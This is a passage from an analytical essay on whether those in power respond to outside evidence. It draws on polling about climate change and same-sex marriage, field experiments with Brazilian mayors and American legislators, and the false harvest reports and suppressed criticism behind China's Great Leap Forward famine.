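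The scientific evidence for human-caused warming became stronger over these years, so evidence alone would have moved both parties in the same direction. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that people rely on political leaders on this issue because most of them can't check the science themselves. But the growing gap between the parties does not prove that leaders caused it, because Gallup interviews different people each year and some doubters may have become Republicans for other reasons.

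Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, used evolution as a comparison to test whether party leaders drive conservatives' doubts about climate change. Many American conservatives doubt both, but party leaders mostly argue about climate. If leaders were responsible, following the news should make conservatives more sceptical about climate and have no effect on their views of evolution. Tesler found this pattern, and news reception was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' climate doubts. A general conservative distrust of science would not easily explain these results. Alternatively, attentive conservatives may hear more about carbon taxes and regulation, dislike them, and come to doubt the problem that is supposed to justify them. Political debate would still be the source of the doubt, but the voters would be doing more than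 copying their leaders.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians influenced Republican voters' views on climate change more than Republican politicians did. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and for each year from 1986. They used software to track party cues in news coverage over the same period. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party elites, especially Democrats. They explain this as a backlash in which Republicans saw the other party championing the issue and turned against it.

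Two trends that move together may share another cause, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which gave further evidence that the cues themselves had an effect. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and may not react as the wider public does. Experiments with real news articles have found mostly modest effects from party cues, but people saw years of climate coverage, so small effects could have added up.

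If the backlash explanation is right, a Democratic politician who repeated the scientists' findings accurately may have made some Republicans more doubtful. Outside reasoning would then have reached part of the elite, as a correction channel requires, but failed to persuade those Republicans because a Democrat passed it on. Danish opposition voters likewise rejected the government's new message about the deficit.

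Donald Trump questions global warming and opposes efforts to limit it, and *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (December 2025) uses his presidency to test whether cues from a like-minded leader drive Republicans' scepticism. An earlier study, *Backlash or reinforcement?* (Sun, Shen and Kejriwal, 2025), gives little support to the idea that Republicans simply follow him. It found that Democrats and independents became more favourable to the climate cause after the 2017 inauguration, while Republicans largely stayed where they were. *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* did find a general fall in climate belief immediately after the November 2016 election, so belief may have dipped briefly before recovering among Democrats and independents.

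Gallup's polling fits the idea of a backlash among Democrats. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal about warming averaged 49% from 2009 to 2016 and 69% since 2017, while the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%. But the Republican average was already low, and many Republicans had probably settled their view before Trump ran for office.

Trump's supporters seem to have followed him on vaccines. *Trumpism, climate and COVID* describes how Trump promoted COVID-19 vaccine development in office but opposed vaccination afterwards, and how his supporters echoed the reversal. The evidence is correlational, but it is more informative than agreement with a position Trump had always held. Supporters might have backed him because they already shared such a position, but that would not explain why their views changed when his did.

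### Same-sex marriage: most politicians came late

In 1996, when Gallup first asked whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, 27% of Americans said yes. The figures below come from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026).

| Poll | Support | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | Congress barred federal recognition in September |
| May 2004 | 42% | Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples later that month |
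| May 2009 | 40% | Iowa's highest court had just legalised such marriages |
| May 2011 | 53% | First majority in the series |
| May 2012 | 50% | President Obama announced his support days later |
| May 2015 | 60% | The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June |
| May 2022 | 71% | Congress protected these marriages in law in December |
| May 2026 | 65% | – |

Earlier questions in a poll can change people's answers, so small movements in this series mean little. Support was 42% in May 2004, when interviewers first asked other questions about gay rights, but 33% that March and 32% that July in polls without those questions. The long rise is far too large for this effect to explain, and the other questions came first in every poll in the table.

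No major-party nominee had run for president in favour of same-sex marriage before 2012. When Obama announced his support that year, about half the country already agreed, and six months later support was 53%, the same as in May 2011. He may have persuaded some groups without the change showing up in national polls, but he clearly did not start the shift in opinion.

Generational replacement, in which older people die and younger ones with different views reach adulthood, explains part of it. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. But roughly 45% of the adults of 2022 had been children or not yet born in 1996. If every one of them supported same-sex marriage and nobody else had changed their mind, support would have reached

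0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 27% ≈ 60%,

which is well short of 71%. If 80% of the newcomers were supporters, the total would be 51%, and replacement would account for a little over half of the 44-point rise. The older adults who survived to 2022 were probably somewhat more favourable than average to begin with, so the true share may be higher. Still, everyone aged 55 or over in 2026 was at least 24 in 1996, and it is very unlikely that anything close to 52% of them supported same-sex marriage then. Many of them must have changed their minds.

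Personal contact is a plausible reason that support for same-sex marriage grew. As more gay people told their families and colleagues, more Americans learned that the issue affected someone they knew. Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, reversed his position in 2013 after learning that his son was gay. The effect is hard to measure because people are more likely to come out to relatives who already accept them. Knowing a gay person would therefore correlate with supporting same-sex marriage even if contact changed nobody's mind.

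Moral views also seem to have shifted before views about the law. In 2010, 52% of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, but only 44% wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. This order is consistent with people first becoming more comfortable with gay people and then reconsidering the law, although other explanations would fit it too.

Activists brought the lawsuits and ran the state campaigns that kept same-sex marriage in the news, and they encouraged people to come out. Their effect is almost impossible to separate from the effect of contact with gay people, because much of their work was encouraging that contact.

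Court rulings do not seem to have persuaded people directly. In polls that did not ask about gay rights first, support for same-sex marriage was 35% in October 2003 and 31% that December, after the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled in favour of same-sex couples. Nationally, support was 60% in the month before the Supreme Court's 2015 decision and 58% in the month after. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance. The courts mattered because they created married couples whom other people could meet and changed the law in states where most voters still objected.

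The change came partly from the elite. Many judges and newspaper editors, who belong to the elite as much as senators do, supported same-sex marriage before the leaders of either party did. But the change did not need party leaders to start it, and it spread for years while most of them were opposed or silent.

Leaders may have had more to do with the recent reversal. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%, while Democratic support stayed at 87%. Republican support is now back to its 2015 level, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). Gallup notes that the fall came as conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes, but the timing alone does not show that the attacks caused it, and they were not mainly about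 marriage. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Still, a decline concentrated in one party looks much more like the split over climate change than like the earlier rise in support, when Republicans were gradually moving in the same direction as everyone else.

### What people can see for themselves

The shift in opinion on same-sex marriage shows that millions of people can revise a firmly held view without waiting for their party's leaders, though whether they corrected a mistake is a moral question that polls cannot settle. People could judge a cousin's or a colleague's relationship from their own experience. Smokers in the 1950s could not judge the danger of smoking that way, because a smoker cannot see a raised death rate and most smokers know somebody who smoked into old age.

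Climate change is an intermediate case because people notice the weather but need scientists to tell them what is causing it and whether one warm winter means anything. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, Gallup found that concern about warming was at least five points higher than the year before. But if their party's leaders dispute the scientists, people's own experience does little to settle the question.

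Leaders can follow public opinion as well as correct it or hold it back, so an insulated elite would not stop every kind of change. People could still change their minds about things they meet in daily life, at least while they were free to discuss them. Errors visible only in statistics would be much harder to correct, because the public has few ways of finding them without experts.

Persuading the public would also not be enough to change policy. Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, but same-sex couples in some states could not marry until the Supreme Court ruled in 2015. A ruling group that did not depend on voters or answer to judges could have left the law as it was.

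## Brazilian mayors and American legislators: how officials respond to evidence

The first step in a correction channel is for someone in power to hear an outside argument and take it seriously. Opinion polls reveal little about this step, but researchers have tested it directly by giving officials evidence on randomly chosen questions and recording what they then believed or did. The officials were more responsive than a cynic would expect, though mostly when the evidence was easy to use and did not bear on a partisan dispute.

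The largest test took place in Brazil, where mayors run local schools and clinics, collect some taxes and have wide freedom over policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that includes over 80% of the country's municipalities. One experiment measured whether officials wanted research and whether it changed their beliefs, and the other measured whether it changed their policies.

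### What officials will pay for a study

In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, answered questions on tablets during breaks at the confederation's conferences. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive skills in their municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of one evaluation, telling them only its location and sample size. Each official held 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give up some to see the result.

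The officials named the most they would pay, and the tablet drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid the price and saw the result. Bidding low reduced their chance of seeing the result without lowering the price, so they had no reason to understate what it was worth to them. They bid 45 tickets on average, worth very roughly US$36, and 99% bid something. Some may have bid out of politeness or confusion, and they were not spending public money. Still, few of them can have thought research was worthless.

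Most participants drew a price of zero, so Hjort and colleagues could see how nearly everyone reacted to the findings, including those who had bid little. They compared the reactions with a simple model of learning:

new belief = (1 − *π*) × old belief + *π* × the study's result.

*π* is the weight a person gives the study, which should be larger when the study is precise or the person was unsure beforehand. On average, the officials gave a study about one-third of the weight. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, and learned that a study had found 0.1, would move to about 0.3. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain of about 0.2. Responses varied widely, and about 28% of officials did not move at all while 15% moved away from the result. However, the tablets accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, which hid small changes and exaggerated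 others.

Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much too small. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio *π*/(1 − *π*), where *π* is the weight an official gives a study, should grow in proportion to the sample. A Colombian study had 1,420 participants, about 10.9 times as many as a Jamaican one with 130. Suppose an official gives the Jamaican study a weight of one-quarter, a ratio of 1 to 3. The Colombian study should then get a ratio of 10.9 to 3, or a weight of 78%. The officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high for the Colombian study, which in this example means a weight of 38%. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both.

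*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a similar weakness among people attending workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The policymakers were mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff, the kind of people who brief ministers. They expected development programmes to work better than researchers did and were more certain of it, despite knowing less about the programmes. All the groups changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad and gave too little weight to how precise a result was. These biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence and their own starting beliefs justified. Researchers were no less biased than officials, so their more modest expectations probably came from having seen more evidence.

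### A 45-minute talk about reminder letters

The second Brazilian experiment began at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian presenter described studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay. In Peru, for example, a simple letter had raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors who attended received a short printed summary.

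Of the mayors invited, 37.9% attended. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which had received invitations. About 32% of the uninvited municipalities were using reminders, and attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Keen mayors were more likely to attend, so the researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, rather than those who came with those who stayed away. They assumed that the talk had affected only the mayors who heard it, so a difference of about 4 points between the two groups implies an effect of about 10 points for each mayor who attended.

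The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. But municipal tax staff, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, reported an increase of the same size. The staff's beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information had apparently spread within the town hall.

It is less certain that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Broockman and Butler found that legislators moved voters about as much by stating a position as by also giving reasons for it. A bare recommendation might have worked on mayors too, but Hjort and colleagues had no group that received one. They also picked an easy case, because reminder letters cost little, bring in money and do not require anyone to admit a serious mistake. Nobody knows how the 62% of invited mayors who stayed away would have reacted, and an insulated elite would consist largely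 of people like them.

### Evidence that officials ignore or misread

American state legislators were much less receptive. In two field experiments reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 of them to look at detailed data on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, despite extensive follow-up, and those who looked judged their constituents' views no more accurately afterwards.

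Legislators may have felt they already knew their districts. They could also easily dismiss the data, since American state and local officials tend to see constituents who disagree with them as less informed. The comparison with Brazil is loose, because a legislator can learn that most voters want something and still have good reasons to oppose it. But these legislators were wrong about what their voters wanted.

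Experiments in Denmark suggest that looking at the data may not be enough, because officials can misread figures that contradict their political views. Researchers showed city councillors a small table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users for two providers of a public service, such as two schools. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%, but councillors had to work them out from the raw numbers. When the providers were labelled A and B, about three-quarters of councillors correctly picked the better one. When they were labelled public and private, 84–98% of councillors whose political views the figures supported got it right, compared with 38–61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most.

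In one version, increasing the evidence from one result to five, all favouring the private provider, widened the gap between the two camps from 28 to 50 points. Councillors who liked the answer became better at finding it, while the others hardly changed. This is an example of *motivated reasoning*, in which people interpret information to reach the conclusion they prefer.

Requiring people to justify their answers, a popular remedy, made ordinary Danes rely less on their political attitudes. Councillors who had to do the same put in more effort but relied on their attitudes more. A likely reason is that voters and colleagues expect politicians to be consistent, so a politician who has to give reasons defends the position they already hold. Public questioning therefore may not make a leader more receptive to evidence, although it can still show everyone else how weak the leader's arguments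 are.

Hjort and colleagues found no such bias on average among the Brazilian officials. The topics probably explain much of the difference. Danish parties have argued for decades over whether private firms should provide public services, whereas reminder letters and programmes for small children were not obviously partisan in Brazil. American voters showed a similar contrast between smoking and climate change.

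### Officemates and allies

Officials copy one another, so evidence can influence even those who have not studied it. Zelizer (2018) examined this in *Legislating while Learning* while working as an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus of an American state legislature. In the first of two experiments, Zelizer briefed 76 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random from 16 bills about military veterans. The briefings covered what each bill would change and what it would cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

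The briefings did not always make bills more popular. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Its sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but legislators who had heard the briefing were still about 17 points less likely to vote for the bill. They seem to have kept heeding the warning after it no longer applied. This was only one bill, though, and Zelizer singled it out for analysis only after the experiment.

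Briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators who supported those bills at an average rate, a briefing raised cosponsorship from about 5% to 11%, but it made little difference among those who rarely did. So the briefings mostly helped legislators find bills they were already inclined to like.

Most members shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party, so Zelizer could measure how much briefing one legislator influenced their officemates. Across both experiments, a briefing raised a legislator's chance of cosponsoring a bill by 4.5 percentage points. If only the officemate was briefed, the chance rose by 3.5 points. If both were, it rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two effects. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019) reports that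 for every ten legislators persuaded, eight officemates followed. This ratio is rough because the 4.5 and 3.5 point estimates are both noisy.

The officemates usually acted a few weeks after the legislators who had heard the briefing, as if copying them. The effect on officemates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently looked for guidance when they would soon have to vote.

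Copying can be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) found that when members of Congress join a new committee, their usual allies start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Members appear to know which of their allies has become better informed. But they still choose among allies, so a good argument may spread within one camp and never reach the other.

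Group discussion may make legislators less reluctant to support the other party's bills. In a third experiment, new legislators from both parties discussed randomly selected bills at their regular meetings. Support for those bills rose, most of all among legislators outside the sponsor's party. They had previously been less willing to back such bills than their general voting record would predict, but this reluctance nearly disappeared after discussion.

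A legislature can also lose a source of expertise without anyone trying to silence it. Before Zelizer arrived, the state had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a general reorganisation. The typical member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the committee's last two-year term and 4.7% in the next. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. The comparison is a simple before-and-after one, but it fits the experimental finding that legislators hold back when they lack information.

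### When officials listen

The messenger probably matters, although the direct evidence is thin. In Zelizer's second experiment, an advocate for a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings instead of the caucus's staffer. In *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), Zelizer estimates that the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7, after adjusting for differences between bills and legislators. The margins of error are large enough that the two may have done equally well. In Brazil, a trusted association hosted the talk and well-known universities backed it, and Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might have responded differently to a local think tank or a newspaper.

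There is better evidence that presentation matters. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they saw its sample size rather than the equivalent margin of error. The Brazilian mayors received a plain explanation and an example of the letter to send, while Kalla and Porter's legislators received information about their voters that didn't point to any particular decision.

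Before choosing a topic, Hjort and colleagues also held surveys and focus groups with 60 mayors, who were worried about their budgets and, in a sense, asking for help. But wanting evidence does not guarantee learning from it. Officials whose municipalities had already run programmes for young children bid the most for research on them, yet changed their beliefs no more than others did.

Officials pay more attention to evidence when ignorance could harm them. In one American experiment, legislators copied their officemates when a vote was coming. In another, researchers sent state legislators letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and re-election chances, and those legislators were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. In Brazil, voters are less likely to re-elect mayors who fail to improve test scores in municipal schools.

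The desire for re-election cannot fully explain how the Brazilian mayors responded. Those who could not run again were as likely to attend the session as those who could, and not substantially less likely to adopt the letters. This is encouraging because it suggests that some politicians simply want their policies to work. But only about one in six of the mayors was in a final term, which is too few for a precise comparison. Those mayors also still had to negotiate their budgets with city councillors and relied on money from higher levels of government.

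All the officials in these experiments faced elections, rivals or superiors. The people briefing them ran no risk, unlike advisers to a ruler who punishes bad news. Most of the policies were cheap or popular, so few officials had to give up anything they cared about. A small group that controlled advanced AI might face no election and no rival, and its most important errors could be the ones that kept it in power. The Brazilian results therefore probably overstate how readily such a group would listen to evidence.

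## The Great Leap Forward: false harvest reports and a silenced critic

Chinese officials who reported bad news between 1958 and 1961 risked their careers and sometimes their lives. Mao Zedong, chairman of the Communist Party, had launched the Great Leap Forward to industrialise the country and reach communism within a few years. The campaign led to the deadliest famine on record, and for about two years the central government kept collecting grain from provinces where people were starving.

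Some of Mao's colleagues had tried to slow him down, including the premier, Zhou Enlai, who argued with him in 1956 about the pace of industrialisation. But in November 1957 Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, and at conferences in 1958 he attacked Zhou and the economic planner Chen Yun as "rightist" until both confessed their mistakes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how cautious provincial leaders lost their posts while enthusiastic ones won promotion. Mao was choosing loyalty over competence, a trade-off that economists have since modelled.

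People feared being called "rightists". In 1957 Mao had invited people to criticise the party, then turned on those he thought had gone too far. The party labelled more than half a million people "bourgeois rightists", according to the historian Zhou (2016) in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*.

By the end of 1958 nearly all peasants belonged to communes, which took over their land and tools. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, had left farming for work such as making steel, and in places crops rotted in the fields. Yet the reported harvests were enormous. In June that year a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others competed to beat it, and by September a report from Guangdong put one rice yield at about 450 tonnes per hectare, almost 300 times the real national average for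 grain. People called these claimed records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

Fan and colleagues compare the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with what they actually grew. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest. Jilin overstated its harvest the least, by 13%. Together the provinces reported about 417 million tonnes, more than twice the 186 million they had grown. The leaders began to worry about a grain surplus, so Mao proposed sowing less, and the area under grain fell by about a tenth in 1959.

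### How a false harvest grows

The state was the only legal buyer of grain, so these reports affected how much food the villages could keep. Until 1957 a village's quota was based on its normal yield in earlier years, but from 1958 it was based on the harvest officials expected that year, so their boasts had much more serious consequences.

Suppose some villages harvest 100 tonnes, and each level of government adds a fairly modest 20% to the figure it receives:

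| Source of the figure | Harvest (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Real harvest | 100 |
| Brigade (a group of villages) | 120 |
| Commune | 144 |
| County | 173 |
| Province | 207 |

If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, close to the usual share in the mid-1950s, it collects 62 tonnes and leaves the villages 38. With honest reports it would have left them 70. If the next harvest falls to 85 tonnes but nobody dares to report less than the year before, the state takes another 62 and leaves 23. An official who then told the truth would appear to be announcing a 59% collapse, so each year of lying makes it harder to report honestly.

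A suspicious leader may not discount the figures enough. If Beijing guessed that the province had added 20%, it would remove only one of the four exaggerations and believe in a harvest of 173 tonnes. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, tried to allow for false reporting but still estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million.

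The example overstates how much grain the state took, because real quotas did not rise in proportion to reported harvests. But it still shows that the final figure can be badly wrong without anyone telling an enormous lie.

Beijing had few other ways to check the harvest reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers were celebrating record harvests. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. Some provincial offices may therefore have held accurate figures while the central government planned with false ones.

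When villages could not deliver grain that existed only in harvest reports, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it. They searched houses, dug under walls and beat people to make them reveal their stores. They treated the missing grain as evidence of sabotage when it should have made them doubt the reports.

### Ambitious officials and rigid quotas

The famine was far worse in some provinces than in others, although all had the same central government. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of archive documents. Provincial leaders' ambitions are one possible reason.

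Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested this by comparing provinces whose leaders held different ranks in the party's Central Committee. Alternate members ranked below full members, who ranked below the Politburo of about 20 people. As Farley (2011) summarises the logic in *Displays of Loyalty*, most Politburo members were veterans of the revolution, so full members without that background had little chance of joining them. Alternate members, by contrast, could realistically hope to become full members, so they had more reason to impress Mao.

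Kung and Chen found that excess grain procurement was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternate members, which they linked to about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. But the *American Political Science Review* warned in a 2023 Expression of Concern that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable.

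*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compares leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, who should have been similar in other ways. The gap in procurement between these two groups was three times the average gap. This design is stronger, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, and there were few provincial leaders to compare. Ambition plausibly made the famine worse, but nobody has established by how much.

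Inflexible quotas could have caused many deaths even if officials had never lied. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces with about 77% of the population. They estimate that after the 1959 harvest the countryside kept enough grain for about 2,330 calories per person per day. People needed about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy child development, and far fewer to survive. So the villages that starved must have had much less grain than others. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, cautions that official output figures may still be somewhat exaggerated and may include unhusked grain, which would mean there was less food.

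Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the government's grain quotas, which it based on past harvests and could not easily change. For example, suppose two regions have equal populations, and the state expects the first to grow 100 tonnes and the second 60. It plans to leave each with 50, so it demands 50 from the first and 10 from the second. If both harvests then fall by 15%, the first region grows 85 tonnes and keeps 35, while the second grows 51 and keeps 41.

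Counties with good natural conditions for growing grain show the same pattern. In the 1990 census they had unusually few survivors born around the time of the famine, which local officials in 1959 could not have falsified. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas explain 32–43% of famine deaths, although they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent 0.45 million tonnes of grain. They argue that quotas became rigid in 1959 because Beijing did not know about the bad harvests. Both explanations may be partly right, since Meng and colleagues also blame poor communication for the slow response.

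### Lushan and the second leap

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter that criticised the radical policies and the false harvest reports but did not mention famine. Mao removed him from office and began a new campaign against rightists.

Peng was about as well placed to persuade Mao as anyone in China. He belonged to the leadership, had a distinguished military record and sent his criticism to Mao in a private letter. He lost his post even though the letter left out the starvation, so a county official could hardly expect to be safe reporting it. Bernstein cites figures released in 1961 showing that the campaign had labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, about 70% of them wrongly. In one Sichuan county, a commune's party secretary announced that any official who refused to take part in beatings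 was a rightist.

The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the 1958 harvest, but the state took a record 39.7% of it, or 28% after selling some back to the countryside. China also exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Based on Meng and colleagues' calorie figures, that was enough to feed about 22 million people for a year.

### How many people died

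Estimates of the death toll mostly range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and some historians in China have suggested 55 million. Fan and colleagues estimate about 1 million excess deaths in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961, which puts their total towards the low end. By these figures, about 70% of the deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after Mao had rejected Peng's criticism. A 2010 book review in New Statesman argues that changing course in the summer of 1959 could have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions. The yearly figures make it plausible that such a change would have prevented most of the deaths.

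The estimates differ largely because historians disagree about how many people would have died anyway. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about 650,000 famine deaths a year, or 2.6 million over four years. Frank Dikötter, the historian who estimated 45 million deaths, assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda considers this implausibly low, because the rate was probably about 25 soon after the 1949 revolution.

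The records are also unreliable. In one Anhui county more than 85,000 people died in 1960, but a local official reported 68,000. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, officials reported more than 140,000 living people who did not exist. Dikötter raised an earlier estimate of 32.5 million deaths partly because archive reports recorded more deaths than published local histories did. Ó Gráda says specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million.

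### What Mao knew

Historians disagree about whether Mao persisted with the Great Leap Forward because nobody told him the truth or because he heard it and ignored it. Better statistics would help a leader in the first situation but achieve little in the second, where somebody has to be able to make him respond.

Fan and colleagues argue that he was not told. They could not observe what anyone knew, so they inferred it from two decisions about grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse famine sold more grain back, which suggests that their officials knew what was happening. Beijing did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

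This is good evidence that provincial officials knew early, but weaker evidence that Mao did not know, because the figures would look the same if he had known and refused to act. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao could not have accepted millions of peasant deaths, since peasants were the base of his power. They also point out that he eventually reversed course.

The state needed peasants to grow its food and build its dams, but that dependence did little to protect them. In March 1959 Mao told a party meeting that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of their grain.

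Mao had also received accurate warnings. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated reports of acute food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. Later that year he read a report on Luliang, a county in Yunnan where officials had made underfed villagers work long hours on irrigation projects. Nearly 24,000 people had died there and in nearby counties by mid-August, and an official who reported the first deaths had been denounced. Mao praised the report and wrote that Yunnan had learned its lesson. The provincial leader responsible later became minister of public security.

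*Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that Mao understood at least part of what caused the famine. In late 1958 he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and recognised that they did this because they feared being called rightists. In the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. After Lushan, he revived the Great Leap policies and officials' fear of being called rightists.

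At the March 1959 meeting, Mao made his most notorious remark, that "It is better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter treats this as evidence that Mao knew about the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. Bernstein reads it as exaggeration, because Mao showed real concern about starvation on other occasions, but thinks it may have encouraged subordinates to be ruthless. Zhou Xun goes further, arguing from the archives that leaders in Beijing knew the extent of the suffering and accepted deaths as necessary to achieve utopia.

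The evidence suggests that by the summer of 1959 Mao had been told enough to know that the Leap was killing people and that fear was making reports unreliable. He then punished a critic in front of the whole party. In 1960 he probably did not know how many people were dying, largely because he had refused to listen earlier. Ó Gráda calls this "culpable ignorance", which seems fair, although "ignorance" may be too generous for the months before Lushan.

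Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (2011) uses county records to argue against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership, while accepting that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths. Local officials also suppressed information on their own initiative. In Guizhou, a county party secretary had the police withhold about 100 letters of complaint. One was addressed to Mao and described mass starvation, and its author ended up doing hard labour.

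### Bodyguards and home villages

In late October 1960 Mao received a report from Xinyang, where hunger and violence had killed about 1.05 million people, roughly 14% of the population. Most had died between October 1959 and April 1960, so the news took at least six months to reach him. He was visibly shaken, though he blamed class enemies and lower officials rather than his own policies.

Mao then bypassed the normal reporting system by sending senior colleagues to investigate the provinces and asking his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, visited his home region in Hunan in early 1961 and turned from a supporter of the Leap into a fierce critic. Peasants there told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made.

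The information came from peasants, as it had in the intercepted letters, but the people now reporting it had Mao's permission, as well as his trust or a high rank. About two-thirds of the documents in Zhou Xun's collection date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered investigations. Local officials could evidently write frank reports once Mao wanted to read them.

Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government began sending workers back to their villages and cutting city rations. Large-scale grain relief came in 1961. Imports rose from about 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million in a year, the state took less from the villages, and families could again cook at home and grow some of their own food. Excess deaths fell by almost four-fifths. By then, according to Fan and colleagues' figures, nearly nine-tenths of the famine's deaths had already occurred.

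At a conference of seven thousand officials in 1962, party members criticised Mao more than ever before, and Liu largely took over. But the party remained closed to criticism from outsiders. That same year, two members of its youth organisation in Nanjing wrote to several party committees urging them to abandon the communes, and the recipients were ordered to destroy the letter. The new openness at the top was not secure either. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu from power.

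### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger to the government and to voters, who can punish a government that does nothing. Sen contrasted China with India, which has had serious food crises since independence but nothing comparable to the Great Leap famine.

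A free Chinese press would probably have exposed the famine in Xinyang months earlier and ridiculed the reported rice yield of 450 tonnes per hectare. Foreign newspapers were little help because their reporters had little access. *Time* magazine repeatedly reported bad weather, even the China specialists at the British embassy did not know what was happening, and prominent Western visitors dismissed reports of famine.

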